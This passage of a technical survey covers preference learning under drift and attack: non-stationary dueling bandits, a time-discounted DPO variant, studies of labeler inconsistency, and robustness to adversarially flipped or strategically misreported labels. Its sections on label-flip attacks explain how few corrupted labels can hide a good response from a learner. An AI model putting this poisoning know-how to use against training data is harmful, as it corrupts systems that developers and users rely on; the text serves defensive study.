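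Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a learner can achieve regret of order √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant switches. They proved that having a Condorcet winner in every round isn't enough to guarantee this. Their counterexample has three options and a fair coin toss in each round. Option 1 always beats option 3 on heads and always loses to it on tails. Option 2 trails the round's winner by a tiny margin, so a learner that always chose it would lose almost nothing, and there are no significant switches.

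But the learner can't find the safe option. Averaged over the coin tosses, every option beats every other exactly half the time, so all labels look like fair coin flips. In another version of the problem, option 1 is the safe one and the labels look identical. Every algorithm therefore has regret of at least T/8 on at least one version. This doesn't contradict the earlier bounds, because S and V_T both grow in proportion to T here.

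Tracking is possible if the options have an order in each round and the margins between them are consistent. If i ranks above j and j above k, then i's margin over k must be at least as large as either of the other two margins and no larger than their sum. The counterexample violates the upper limit, because option 1 beats option 3 by the largest possible margin while both barely differ from option 2. When both conditions hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of √(KLT), up to a factor of log³T, without knowing L. That factor is about 2,600 for a million rounds, so with 10 options the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until there are several billion rounds.

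The dynamic Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, whatever path θ_t takes. But a mixed pool of labelers may not, even if each labeler does. Suppose a third of the labelers rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c*, another third rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. If everyone answers reliably, *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each two thirds of the time. No response is a Condorcet winner, so the guarantees for ANACONDA and for Suk and Agarwal's algorithm do not apply.

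### A different definition of the winner

The Borda winner is the option with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, and it always exists, apart from ties. In the example where options 2 and 3 alternate, option 1 has a Borda score of 55%, while whichever of the other two is ahead has (45% + 100%)/2 = 72.5%. The Borda winner changes every round, although the Condorcet winner never does. Whether the labelers appear steady or unstable therefore depends on which winner the developer wants to follow.

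Borda winners are also harder to learn. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) gives an optimal regret rate of L^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for K options, T rounds and L significant changes. With one change, 10 options and a million rounds, this is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for √(KT).

The rate is slower because the learner has to compare options with random opponents, many of them poor, to estimate their Borda scores. If it uses n rounds for these tests, it incurs regret of about n during them and about √(K/n) in each later round from the remaining error. The total, n + T·√(K/n), is smallest when n is about K^(1/3)·T^(2/3). A learner following a Condorcet winner can instead stop using poor options and keep learning from duels between good ones.

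Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two winners are the same. When a mixed pool of labelers doesn't fit that model, standard reward modelling ranks the Borda winner first, at least if every pair of responses appears equally often. This is because a maximum-likelihood fit then ranks responses by total wins.

### Giving old comparisons less weight

Developers often have a fixed, dated collection of comparisons and want a policy that suits people now. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, to this problem. DPO uses the closed form for the regularized optimum. Solving that formula for the reward gives

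r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x),

and the last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The policy itself therefore implies a reward gap for each comparison:

h_i(π) = β·log(π(a_i|x_i)/π_ref(a_i|x_i)) − β·log(π(b_i|x_i)/π_ref(b_i|x_i)),

where a_i is the response that the labeler preferred. Ordinary DPO minimizes the sum of −log σ(h_i(π)). The new method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the comparison's age:

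Loss(π) = −Σ γ^(T − t_i − 1)·log σ(h_i(π)).

Here T is the present, t_i is the time of comparison i, and γ is between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have weight 1, those one step older have weight γ, and so on. The weights of all past steps sum to at most 1/(1 − γ), which measures the length of the method's memory. As γ approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues balance noise against staleness, as in the restart argument, by setting

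γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)),

where B_T is an upper limit on the path length of the optimal policy's parameters.

One test of the method used a small synthetic problem with d = 8, T = 100 and 20 comparisons per step. The eight parameters form four pairs, and each pair makes a quarter turn around a circle of radius 1 during the middle third of the period. Each turn has length π/2, so the four simultaneous turns have a combined length of √4·π/2 = π. Setting B_T = π in the formula gives γ = 1 − √(π/800), or about 0.94, and a memory of about 16 steps. At step 100, about 90% of the weight falls on comparisons made after the drift ended.

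In this test, the exact value of γ hardly mattered between 0.5 and 0.97, which correspond to memories of 2 and 33 steps. NS-DPO correctly predicted more than 80% of new comparisons throughout that range. Above 0.97, it began to resemble ordinary DPO, which did worst. A sliding window, which drops old comparisons entirely, worked best at about 33 steps, the length of the final stable period.

### What the NS-DPO theorem covers

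Son and colleagues state that, with this γ, the trained policy's expected reward at time T falls short of the regularized optimum's by at most about

d·B_T^(1/2)·n^(−1/4),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. For rewards between 0 and 1, d = 8 and B_T = π, the expression falls below 1 only after about 40,000 comparisons.

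The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Labelers choose according to the dynamic Bradley–Terry model, and every comparison has a date.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that each response's probability is proportional to exp(φ(x, y)ᵀθ), with bounded features and parameters.
- The developer knows B_T.
- The reference model's responses vary in every direction of the feature space.
- Each time step has a similar number of comparisons, so n grows in proportion to T.

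These assumptions can't be sufficient because they limit the total drift but not its timing. Suppose labelers keep the same preferences throughout the data and reverse them in the last step before T. B_T is then fixed, so the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. But the data contain no comparisons from after the reversal, so no algorithm could learn about it. The bound is plausible only if the drift is spread fairly evenly or ends well before T, as it does in the synthetic test.

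The bound also applies to a single policy at a single time. Dynamic regret sums the losses of every policy deployed, and those policies would influence which responses labelers see next. Son and colleagues leave the online version to future work. Their benchmark includes the KL penalty with a fixed reference model, so the bound doesn't count any reward lost because of the penalty. Jeon and colleagues warn that a fixed reference can cause a loss proportional to T when preferences drift.

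### Tests on a language model

Son and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons with simulated drift over 100 steps. They measured how often the trained model's implied reward ranked new pairs of responses correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

One set used survey answers about global issues, with preferences that gradually shifted from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO scored above 60% in all three cases, while methods that ignored time scored around 55%. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

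In another set, the labels came from one reward model before a certain step and from another after it. Son and colleagues varied when the switch happened and the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the switch came late and most labels changed, ordinary methods largely learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO did up to 20 percentage points better. The methods did about equally well when the models disagreed on 70% of comparisons or fewer, and also when preferences didn't change.

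The advantage comes from the weights. If preferences switch at step 81, only 20% of the data reflect the new preferences, but with γ = 0.95, the value used in this test, those comparisons carry about 64% of the weight.

The third set shifted from labels that rewarded helpfulness to labels that rewarded safety. NS-DPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 10 points when the shift was gradual. When the shift was sudden, its lead was larger for more recent changes. But Son and colleagues chose γ for this test using a formula that includes the date of the change, which a developer may not know.

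Their theoretical formula would have helped little with these models. They suggest taking the features from the language model's last hidden layer, which has 4,096 dimensions in Llama-2-7B. With that many dimensions, T = 100 and B_T = π, the formula would give γ = 0.997 and a memory of about 360 steps, which is almost no discounting.

None of the simulated drift came from a person changing their mind. The surveys compare different people in different countries, which is closer to a change in the pool of labelers. The experiments show that discounting older labels works when recent labels are the right ones to follow, but they can't show how often that is true of human feedback.

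*Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single conversation, where a user may change what they want from one message to the next. It treats each turn as a round and uses a dynamic regret argument to choose how quickly to reduce the weight of old turns.

### How steady people's judgements are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. Participants could take part in up to five sessions over two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, in random order and with the patients' positions shuffled so that people would not recognize the repeats.

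Of the 1,227 people who passed all attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them. On average, they departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, which suggests some real drift, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, how steady their answers were and how steady their fitted models were. The 153 people in the less steady half on both measures were harder to predict than the 147 in the steadier half on both. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage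 points higher for the less steady group. The difference was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices.

That gap alone doesn't show that preferences drifted. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a perfect model will mispredict 20% of their answers. Better evidence comes from models trained on a single session and tested on later ones. For the least steady group, errors rose significantly with time for three of the four possible choices of training session.

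The study used laypeople and hypothetical patients, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to change. Professional labelers may also behave differently, but other studies find similar inconsistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged passages from research papers, and 80 of the items secretly appeared twice. The annotators repeated their own labels on 61 and 67 of these items. One annotator switched three items to "annoying" and four away from it, a near balance that looks like noise. The other's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches done on different days but stayed flat within each batch, which looks more like a sudden shift.

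Labeling may change how people judge. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence in the same texts before and after a long labeling task. Agreement between their two sets of labels averaged 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for others. Some inconsistency may be a good sign, since annotators who became more skilled would label some texts differently the second time.

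### Can anyone measure the drift?

Many of the bounds require V_T or B_T, but adding up the observed changes in preferences overestimates them. Suppose a developer collects 100 labels on the same pair of responses in each of 100 rounds, and adds up the absolute changes in the share of wins from round to round. If the true win probability is always 50%, random error changes the share by about 5.6 percentage points per round on average. The estimate of V_T is then about 5.6 instead of zero. A developer who used it in the restart rule from earlier would discard the data about every seven rounds, even though preferences had not changed.

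Drift can also be undetectable from the labels. In Suk and Agarwal's counterexample, V_T grows in proportion to T, but the labels look exactly as they would if the three options were always equally good. With one label per round, no amount of data can distinguish the two cases. Two labels per round on the same pair would make the difference easy to see, because under drift both labelers would always agree about options 1 and 3.

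Repeated questions can separate drift from noise in a single person's answers too. Suppose someone chooses *a* over *b* with probability p₁ in one session and p₂ in the next, and the answers are otherwise independent. Then

disagreement between sessions = average disagreement within sessions + (p₁ − p₂)².

For example, if a labeler's probability of preferring one response over another falls from 80% to 70% between sessions, two answers from the same session differ 37% of the time on average, and two answers from different sessions differ 38% of the time, so the drift adds one percentage point of disagreement.

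Detecting a difference this small takes about 19,000 repeated pairs of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. Drift is much easier to detect if all labelers move in the same direction, because the overall share of wins also falls from 80% to 70%, and about 150 labels per session are enough to show that. When some people move towards *a* and others towards *b*, the average may not change at all. A developer can ignore such drift when training one model for everyone, but not when training a model for each person.

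Slow drift is the hardest to detect, but ignoring it does the least harm in the short run. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) compares a learner that restarts when it detects a change with one that gradually discounts old data. Although the discounting learner was given the true amount of variation in each run, the restarting learner did better in simulations when drift was slow, because recent rewards then look much as they would if nothing had changed. The discounting learner could do better when drift was faster.

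A developer can avoid estimating V_T by training with several values of γ and keeping the one whose model best predicts the newest labels. This works only if the newest labels are the right standard to judge by.

### Whether to follow a change

Dynamic regret treats every change in the labels as a change in what the model should do. In the kidney study, nearly 200 participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. The participants may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later choices are the better guide, or they may have grown tired and stopped considering all the information, in which case their earlier choices are. NS-DPO would follow the later choices either way. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues suggest also asking people for their reasons.

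Some changes in ratings reflect new information about a response rather than new values. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots and to rate them again after a related email arrived. Both ratings were obtained for 71 conversations, on average about 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of them and fell in 32 of those. One participant had relied on ChatGPT to tell colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed. The sample is tiny, and the result for trust (p = 0.045) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the five qualities tested.

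If the pattern is real, discounting old labels wouldn't help. The participants probably wanted accurate answers all along, and their first ratings were too generous because they had not yet checked the answers. Future immediate ratings will have the same fault. The developer would need to give more weight to delayed ratings, however old they are.

In other cases there may be no preference to follow. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research from the 1960s in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart answered almost at random. They argue that some RLHF labels are similar, especially on contested questions of value. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent labels can therefore push a model in one direction instead of cancelling out. But the result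 doesn't show that the remaining annotators were right, and removing people who find a question difficult may discard some of the most careful judgements.

Refusing to follow changes in people's values has risks too. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that AI assistants that adapt too little could lock people into outdated values. They simulated people whose values adapt to a changing society, each with a personal assistant. The assistant estimates its user's values with a moving average that gives a weight of λ to the newest values, so if those values move at a steady speed v, the estimate lags by v/λ. The simulation assumes that values are useful to the extent that they fit current conditions, so it builds in a benefit from keeping up. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that society's norms are always right.

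The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a person whose values change should weigh the values of their past, present and future selves. A developer could apply part of this idea by measuring regret against the best policy for an average of θ over the past year, instead of the best policy for θ_t. This benchmark would change more slowly, so it would be easier to track, and a few weeks of unusual labels would barely affect it.

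A model trained against the yearly average would also respond slowly when people have good reason to change their answers. The summary of *Right Now, Wrong Then* uses the example of how good language models are at mathematics. A good answer from 2020 would be badly out of date by 2025, but the model could keep giving it for months after labelers had begun to reject it.

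## Flipped and adversarial labels

A developer who adapts a model to every change in the labels also adapts it to the changes an attacker makes. Theorists model hostile feedback in two ways, and low regret means something different in each.

In the corruption model, labelers have a true preference that never changes, and an adversary flips at most C of their labels. Regret measures how far the learner's choices fall short under that true preference. In the adversarial model, the win probabilities can follow any sequence, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed option on that sequence. This model has no true preference behind the labels, so manipulated labels count as genuine.

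Suppose labelers truly prefer response *a* to response *b* 60% of the time, and an adversary flips a third of *a*'s wins over a million comparisons. Response *b* then wins 60% of the recorded comparisons. A learner that quickly settles on *b* has almost no regret in the adversarial model, because *b* is the best response on the recorded labels. In the corruption model, which measures regret against the true preferences, the same learner has regret of 0.1 per round, or about 100,000 in total.

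Saha and Gaillard (2022) show in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* that true regret is at most the regret on the corrupted labels plus C. Here C is 200,000, so low regret on the corrupted labels guarantees very little about true regret.

### Limiting the effect of one label

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies the corruption model for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features. The adversary is strong, meaning it sees both responses and the true label before deciding whether to flip the label.

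Let φ be the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood, but gives each comparison a weight of

w = min(1, τ/u), where u = √(φᵀA⁻¹φ).

Up to constants, the matrix A is the sum of w·φφᵀ over the earlier comparisons, and u is larger when those comparisons provide less information about the current one. For example, if nearly all earlier pairs differed only in length, the first pair that differs in politeness has a large u. Its label would strongly influence the estimate, so a false label would do the most harm there. The learner caps that influence by reducing the weight w. It then picks the next pair with the highest sum of the two estimated rewards and a bonus for uncertainty.

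The weights keep the cost of flips separate from the cost of learning. In the units of u, random noise moves the estimate by about √d, and one flip moves it by at most w·u, which is never more than τ. With τ = √d/C, all C flips together move it by at most √d, so the error is of the same order as with clean labels. The regret in a round is then at most about √d·u. Leaving out logarithms, the sum of w·u² over all rounds is at most about d, which limits the regret from two kinds of rounds:

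- In rounds with full weight, the values of u add up to at most √(dT), so these rounds contribute d√T.
- In rounds with reduced weight, w·u² equals τ·u. The values of u add up to at most d/τ = √d·C, so these rounds contribute dC.

The regret is therefore of order d√T + dC. With d = 10 and a million rounds, clean labels give a regret of 10,000. Flipping 1,000 labels, one in a thousand, adds another 10,000.

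Without the weights, a single flip could move the estimate by about 1 instead of τ, and the same calculation gives an extra term of C√(dT), which is about 3.2 million for 1,000 flips. The earliest corruption bounds for bandits also multiplied C by a function of T. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), bounds that add a separate term for C have since become the standard benchmark.

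The full theorem divides both terms by κ, the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into win probabilities. Di and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every such function. In the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between −B and B, 1/κ is about 9.5 when B = 1 and 405 when B = 3.

A second algorithm removes 1/κ from the √T term, but not from the term for flips. A learner that has found good responses mostly compares responses with similar rewards, where the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4. But a strong adversary can save its flips for comparisons between responses with very different rewards, where the slope is small. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and flips that cut this to 98.3% make the difference look like 4.1. At B = 1, about 105 flips add as much regret to this bound as learning from clean labels does.

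Late labels affect the regret bound much as flipped labels do. *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays* (Oh, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting and proves a regret bound of order d(√T + C + D). D is the average delay in rounds if delays are random, or the square root of the total delay if an adversary controls them. Labels that arrive 1,000 rounds late on average therefore add about as much to the bound as 1,000 flips, which matters for ratings that people give only after checking an answer.

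### A constant share of false labels

If the adversary flips 1% of all labels, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. A better algorithm would not prevent this linear growth. Suppose either *a* or *b* is better and would win 60% of comparisons without corruption, but the adversary flips a sixth of the better response's wins, or about 10% of all labels. Every label then looks like a fair coin toss whichever response is better, so the learner behaves the same way in both cases. Averaged over the two cases, it picks the wrong response half the time and loses 0.05 per round, so its regret is at least T/20 in one of them.

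An adversary needs even fewer flips when there are many options. To hide one good response among d that seem equally plausible, it only has to flip the label when the learner tests that response. If the learner spreads its tests evenly, this happens roughly once every d rounds, so C flips can hide the good response for about dC rounds.

Random flips do much less damage than adversarial ones. If every label has a 10% chance of being flipped, a true win rate of 60% falls to 58%, and the better response still wins. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as depending on the comparison and corrects the training loss for it. If that model is correct, the corrected loss on the flipped data has the same minimum as the ordinary loss on clean data. An adversary has no reason to follow such a model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*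 (2026) notes that most robust methods for fixed datasets assume random noise, and proposes versions of DPO for a limited number of adversarial flips.

### Not knowing how many labels are false

The weights depend on C, the number of flipped labels, which a developer rarely knows. Di and colleagues suggest choosing a tolerance C̄ in advance. The regret is of order d√T + dC̄ if the adversary flips at most C̄ labels, but there is no guarantee if it flips more. A tolerance of √T, or 1,000 flips in a million rounds, keeps the bound at order d√T, the same as with a tolerance of zero.

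No algorithm can do much better against a strong adversary. Di and colleagues cite a proof that an algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean labels must have linear regret in some cases once the number of flips exceeds some multiple of √T. A learner that does better on clean labels tests worse-looking responses less often, so an adversary needs fewer flips to hide a good response among them. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) points out that standard optimistic algorithms can have linear regret once the corruption exceeds order log T, and log T is only about 14 for a million rounds.

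A learner can reduce the harm from corrupted labels by learning more slowly. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses a gradient method for dueling bandits that can be tuned to withstand an unknown amount of corruption. On some problems, its regret over T rounds is at least of order T^(3/4) even when every label is correct. For a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

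A weak adversary, which must decide what to corrupt before seeing the learner's choice, is easier to handle. For numerical rewards and independently drawn contexts, *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a bound of order d√T + d^(3/2)·C that holds even when C is unknown. But a dishonest labeler sees both responses before choosing between them, so the strong adversary is the more realistic model for RLHF.

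### Several imperfect sources

Developers often collect labels from many people and from other AI models. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, studied M sources that all label the same comparison in each round. One output comes from the learner and the other from a fixed reference policy. Let p*_t be the ideal probability that the learner's output wins, and p_t^m the probability according to source m. Every source has to satisfy

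Σ|p_t^m − p*_t| ≤ ω, with the sum running over all T rounds.

Their algorithm has regret of order √(T/M) + ω, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem. They also proved that no algorithm can beat the larger of the two terms.

Over a million rounds with perfect sources, going from one source to 100 reduces the bound from 1,000 to 100. If each source is off by 0.1 percentage points on average, ω is 1,000 and the bound falls only from 2,000 to 1,100. Averaging the sources cancels their random errors but not a bias they share. For the first term to exceed ω with 100 sources, the average deviation has to be below 0.01 percentage points.

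Shi and colleagues also analysed an optimistic learner that weights all labels equally and allows only for random noise. On some problems its regret is at least of order ω√T, up to a maximum of order T. With ω = 32 and a million rounds, that is about 32,000, compared with about 1,000 for the weighted algorithm. The multiplied term in the calculation for unweighted labels therefore reflects regret that actually occurs, at least for this kind of learner. The bias shifts the learner's estimate so that its range of plausible estimates no longer includes the truth, and the learner then keeps choosing what the bias favours.

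Shi and colleagues motivate their model with labelers who differ systematically and persistently, but their theorem gives little protection in that case. A source that is off by one percentage point in every round has ω = T/100, so the bound grows linearly in T. Sublinear regret requires the average mismatch to shrink towards zero, which doesn't happen when labelers have lasting disagreements about what makes a good answer.

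### Protecting the worst outcomes

Flipped labels can do more damage when a developer cares mainly about a model's worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level q is the average reward over the worst fraction q of outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapted uncertainty weighting to this objective. With at most C flips, their regret bound is of order

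(d/κ)·√(T/q) + dC/(κq).

At q = 0.01, the ordinary learning term is 10 times as large as it would be for average reward, and the flip term is 100 times as large. CVaR can give a bad outcome up to 1/q times its usual weight, but the weights still average to one across all outcomes. That average limits the effect of random errors, which are spread over all outcomes. An adversary can instead concentrate its flips on the few heavily weighted outcomes.

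Ni and Lai simulated four attacks over 6,000 rounds, with 20 flips and q = 0.2. The attacks flipped labels at random, used knowledge of the true preference, or promoted a particular wrong choice. The weighted learner's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A learner that gave all labels equal weight and allowed for flips by widening its margin of error everywhere had regret between 5,367 and 5,505. The weighted learner did better in all ten trials of every attack.

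A third learner, which ignored the possibility of false labels, sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones because its margin of error was narrower. That margin became less reliable as the number of flips increased. With 80 flips, the true reward fell outside it at some point in every trial. In these simulations, weighting preserved a guarantee with less regret than uniform caution.

### When the labels define the truth

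The adversarial model needs no limit on false labels, because no label is false. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, allow any sequence of win probabilities that the environment fixes in advance. Their benchmark is the option with the highest total Borda score, its average chance of beating another option. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, repeats four steps:

1. The learner draws two options, x and y, independently from its current probabilities q.
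2. It observes which one wins.
3. If x wins, it credits x with 1/(K·q(x)·q(y)), where K is the number of options. Otherwise nobody gets any credit.
4. It applies exponential weights to the total credits and mixes in a small share γ of the uniform distribution.

The credit corrects for how rarely a pair comes up. With four options, if x has probability 0.2 and y has probability 0.5, x gets a credit of 2.5 for beating y. On average, an option's credit equals its mean chance of winning against all K options, counting a duel with itself as a tie.

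Rare pairs produce very large credits, which makes the estimates noisy. The uniform share limits their variance to about K/γ, but it can add up to γ regret per round. Choosing γ to balance these two effects gives a regret bound of 6·(K·log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), which is about 171,000 for 10 options and a million rounds. Saha and colleagues proved that K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is the best possible order.

As with drifting preferences, the rate is slow because Borda scores require duels with poor options, not because of the adversary. Known features do not remove the problem. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3)·T^(2/3) for fixed preferences with d features.

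Saha and Gaillard achieve a rate of √(KT) with a different benchmark, which measures how much more often a fixed option would have beaten the options the learner chose. Under this benchmark, the learner doesn't have to keep dueling poor options. Their algorithm, Versatile-DB, runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, as Saha and Gupta's method for drifting preferences does. Its expected regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 on any sequence, or about 12,650 in the same example. This is far below the bound for Dueling-EXP3, but the two bounds aren't directly comparable because Saha and Gaillard's benchmark depends on the learner's own choices.

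### One algorithm for steady and hostile feedback

A learner usually can't tell in advance whether its feedback will be steady or adversarial. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms achieve a good regret rate in either case without being told which one applies. Versatile-DB was the first such algorithm for general dueling bandits. It runs copies of mirror descent, each with a regularizer based on the sum of the square roots of the probabilities instead of entropy.

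If preferences are fixed and one option beats each other option k with probability 1/2 + Δ_k, the regret of Versatile-DB after T rounds is at most about Σ(4·log T + 12)/Δ_k. With 10 options and Δ_k = 0.1 for each k, the full bound is about 6,100 after a million rounds and 7,800 after 100 million. The worst-case bound rises to about 126,000 after 100 million rounds.

If an adversary corrupts these fixed preferences, the bound rises by only 2C. The factor of K is missing because Saha and Gaillard count C differently, including every duel against the true winner whose result the adversary changes, even if the learner never holds it. Making the best of ten options lose to all the others in one round can therefore add 9 to C.

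*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) extends these guarantees to learners that show several options at once and see only which one won. Its method fills all the places with copies of two options and passes the result to Versatile-DB. This at most doubles the worst-case bound, though the extra places are wasted. The theorem assumes that the same option is a Condorcet winner in every round. An adversary may change that option's winning margins but can never make it lose most of its duels, which rules out the attack in the opening example.

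Akash and colleagues also propose an algorithm for Borda regret. It first assumes that preferences are fixed and drops options that look worse. If later duels deviate too far from the early ones, it switches permanently to a method like Dueling-EXP3. For arbitrary preferences, they state a regret bound of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), plus a smaller term, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The algorithm as described cannot achieve that bound. Once only one option is left, the learner duels it against itself, so it learns nothing. It also makes random checks, but their frequency falls as K·(log t)/t. Suppose there are ten options and a billion rounds. In the first half, option 1 wins all its duels and the rest tie. In the second half, option 1 loses all its duels and option 2 wins all of its own. The learner settles on option 1 within a few million rounds, then makes only about 140 random checks in the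 second half, spread over 45 pairs. Switching requires a deviation of more than 50 wins on a single pair. The learner therefore stays with option 1 and has a regret of about 220 million, while the stated bound is about 4 million before constants.

Real changes and false labels can also occur together. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies numerical rewards that change arbitrarily while a strong adversary corrupts what the learner observes. Regret is measured on the uncorrupted rewards, including their real changes. The learner has to know the corruption level C in advance, so someone must first decide how much of the feedback to distrust.

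### The logarithmic rate under attack

None of these bounds keeps the logarithmic rate of KL-penalized learning. The bounds for uncertainty weighting apply to ordinary regret and contain √T even when C is zero. Versatile-DB has a logarithmic rate for fixed preferences, but this comes from clear margins between the options, not from a penalty. Zhao and colleagues' bound for KL-UCB assumes uncorrupted rewards.

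A rough calculation suggests that a fixed number of flipped labels could leave the regret's growth rate unchanged, provided the learner keeps comparing the relevant responses. Suppose it compares the same two nearly equal responses in every round. After t rounds, C flips can change the observed win rate by at most C/t, which changes the estimated reward gap by about 4C/t. The loss under a KL penalty is quadratic in this error, so once the error is small, the flips add at most about 2C²/(βt²) to the regret in that round. These additions have a finite sum, so the flips would add only a fixed amount to the total regret.

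A weak penalty undermines this argument because the learner stops making the comparisons that would correct its error. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, a response that seems worse comes up once in 22,000 rounds, so an adversary can keep it looking bad for a million rounds by interfering with at most about 45 comparisons. Greedy sampling draws one response of each pair from the reference model, which forces the adversary to interfere with more comparisons, but only if the reference model produces that response reasonably often.

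## Labelers who misreport to gain influence

The corruption model limits how many labels an adversary can flip but doesn't include a motive for flipping them. A strategic labeler misreports because it benefits them, so a developer may be able to get honest labels by changing the incentives. Suppose ten users rate a response from 0 to 10 and the developer uses the average. Nine of them give it a 5, and the tenth thinks it deserves a 7. An honest rating brings the average to 5.2, while a rating of 10 brings it to 5.5, closer to what the tenth user wants. A user who exaggerates in every round supplies a constant share of false labels, and guarantees that assume limited label flipping give little protection against this.

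People do misreport in similar situations. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) cites evidence that weather forecasters announce a 5% chance of rain as 25%, because the public dislikes being surprised by rain. Some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, claim experience they lack to get better-paid work.

Whether a developer can prevent misreporting depends mostly on what labelers want. If they want the developer to give their reports a high weight, some algorithms make honesty the labelers' best strategy and still have low regret. If they want the model to behave in a particular way, honesty is much harder to secure.

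### Scoring rules that reward honesty

Suppose a labeler believes that the first of two responses is better with probability b, and reports a probability p. The developer later learns the outcome r, which is 1 if the first response was better and 0 otherwise. The developer then multiplies the labeler's weight by 1 − α·ℓ(p, r), where ℓ is a loss function and α is the step size. This update is incentive compatible if reporting p = b always maximizes the labeler's expected weight.

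A loss function is proper if an honest report always minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. A proper scoring rule is the equivalent for a score to be maximized. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that a weight update is incentive compatible exactly when its multiplier is a proper scoring rule.

Squared error is strictly proper, because its expected value is

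b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The labeler controls only the last term, which is zero for an honest report. Absolute error is not a proper loss. The table shows the expected losses of a labeler who believes the probability is 0.7.

| Report | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under squared error, a labeler who reports 0.9 loses more weight on average than an honest one. Under absolute error, the best report is 1, because anyone who leans even slightly towards an outcome does best by claiming to be certain of it. This can destroy useful information. In one of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's examples, two experts give an outcome probabilities of 0.49 and 1. Together their beliefs clearly favour that outcome, but they report 0 and 1, which is a tie.

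Even with a proper loss, labelers can gain influence by misreporting if the algorithm turns losses into weights in the wrong way. Exponential weights, also known as Hedge, multiplies a labeler's weight by exp(−α·ℓ), where ℓ is the loss and α is the step size. This function flattens out as the loss grows, so a large error reduces the weight less than proportionally, and labelers benefit from exaggerating their confidence. With squared error and α = 1, a labeler who believes 0.7 maximizes expected weight by reporting about 0.81. With α = 0.1, the best report is about 0.71, so a small step size removes most of the incentive to misreport.

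### Regret when the loss is absolute error

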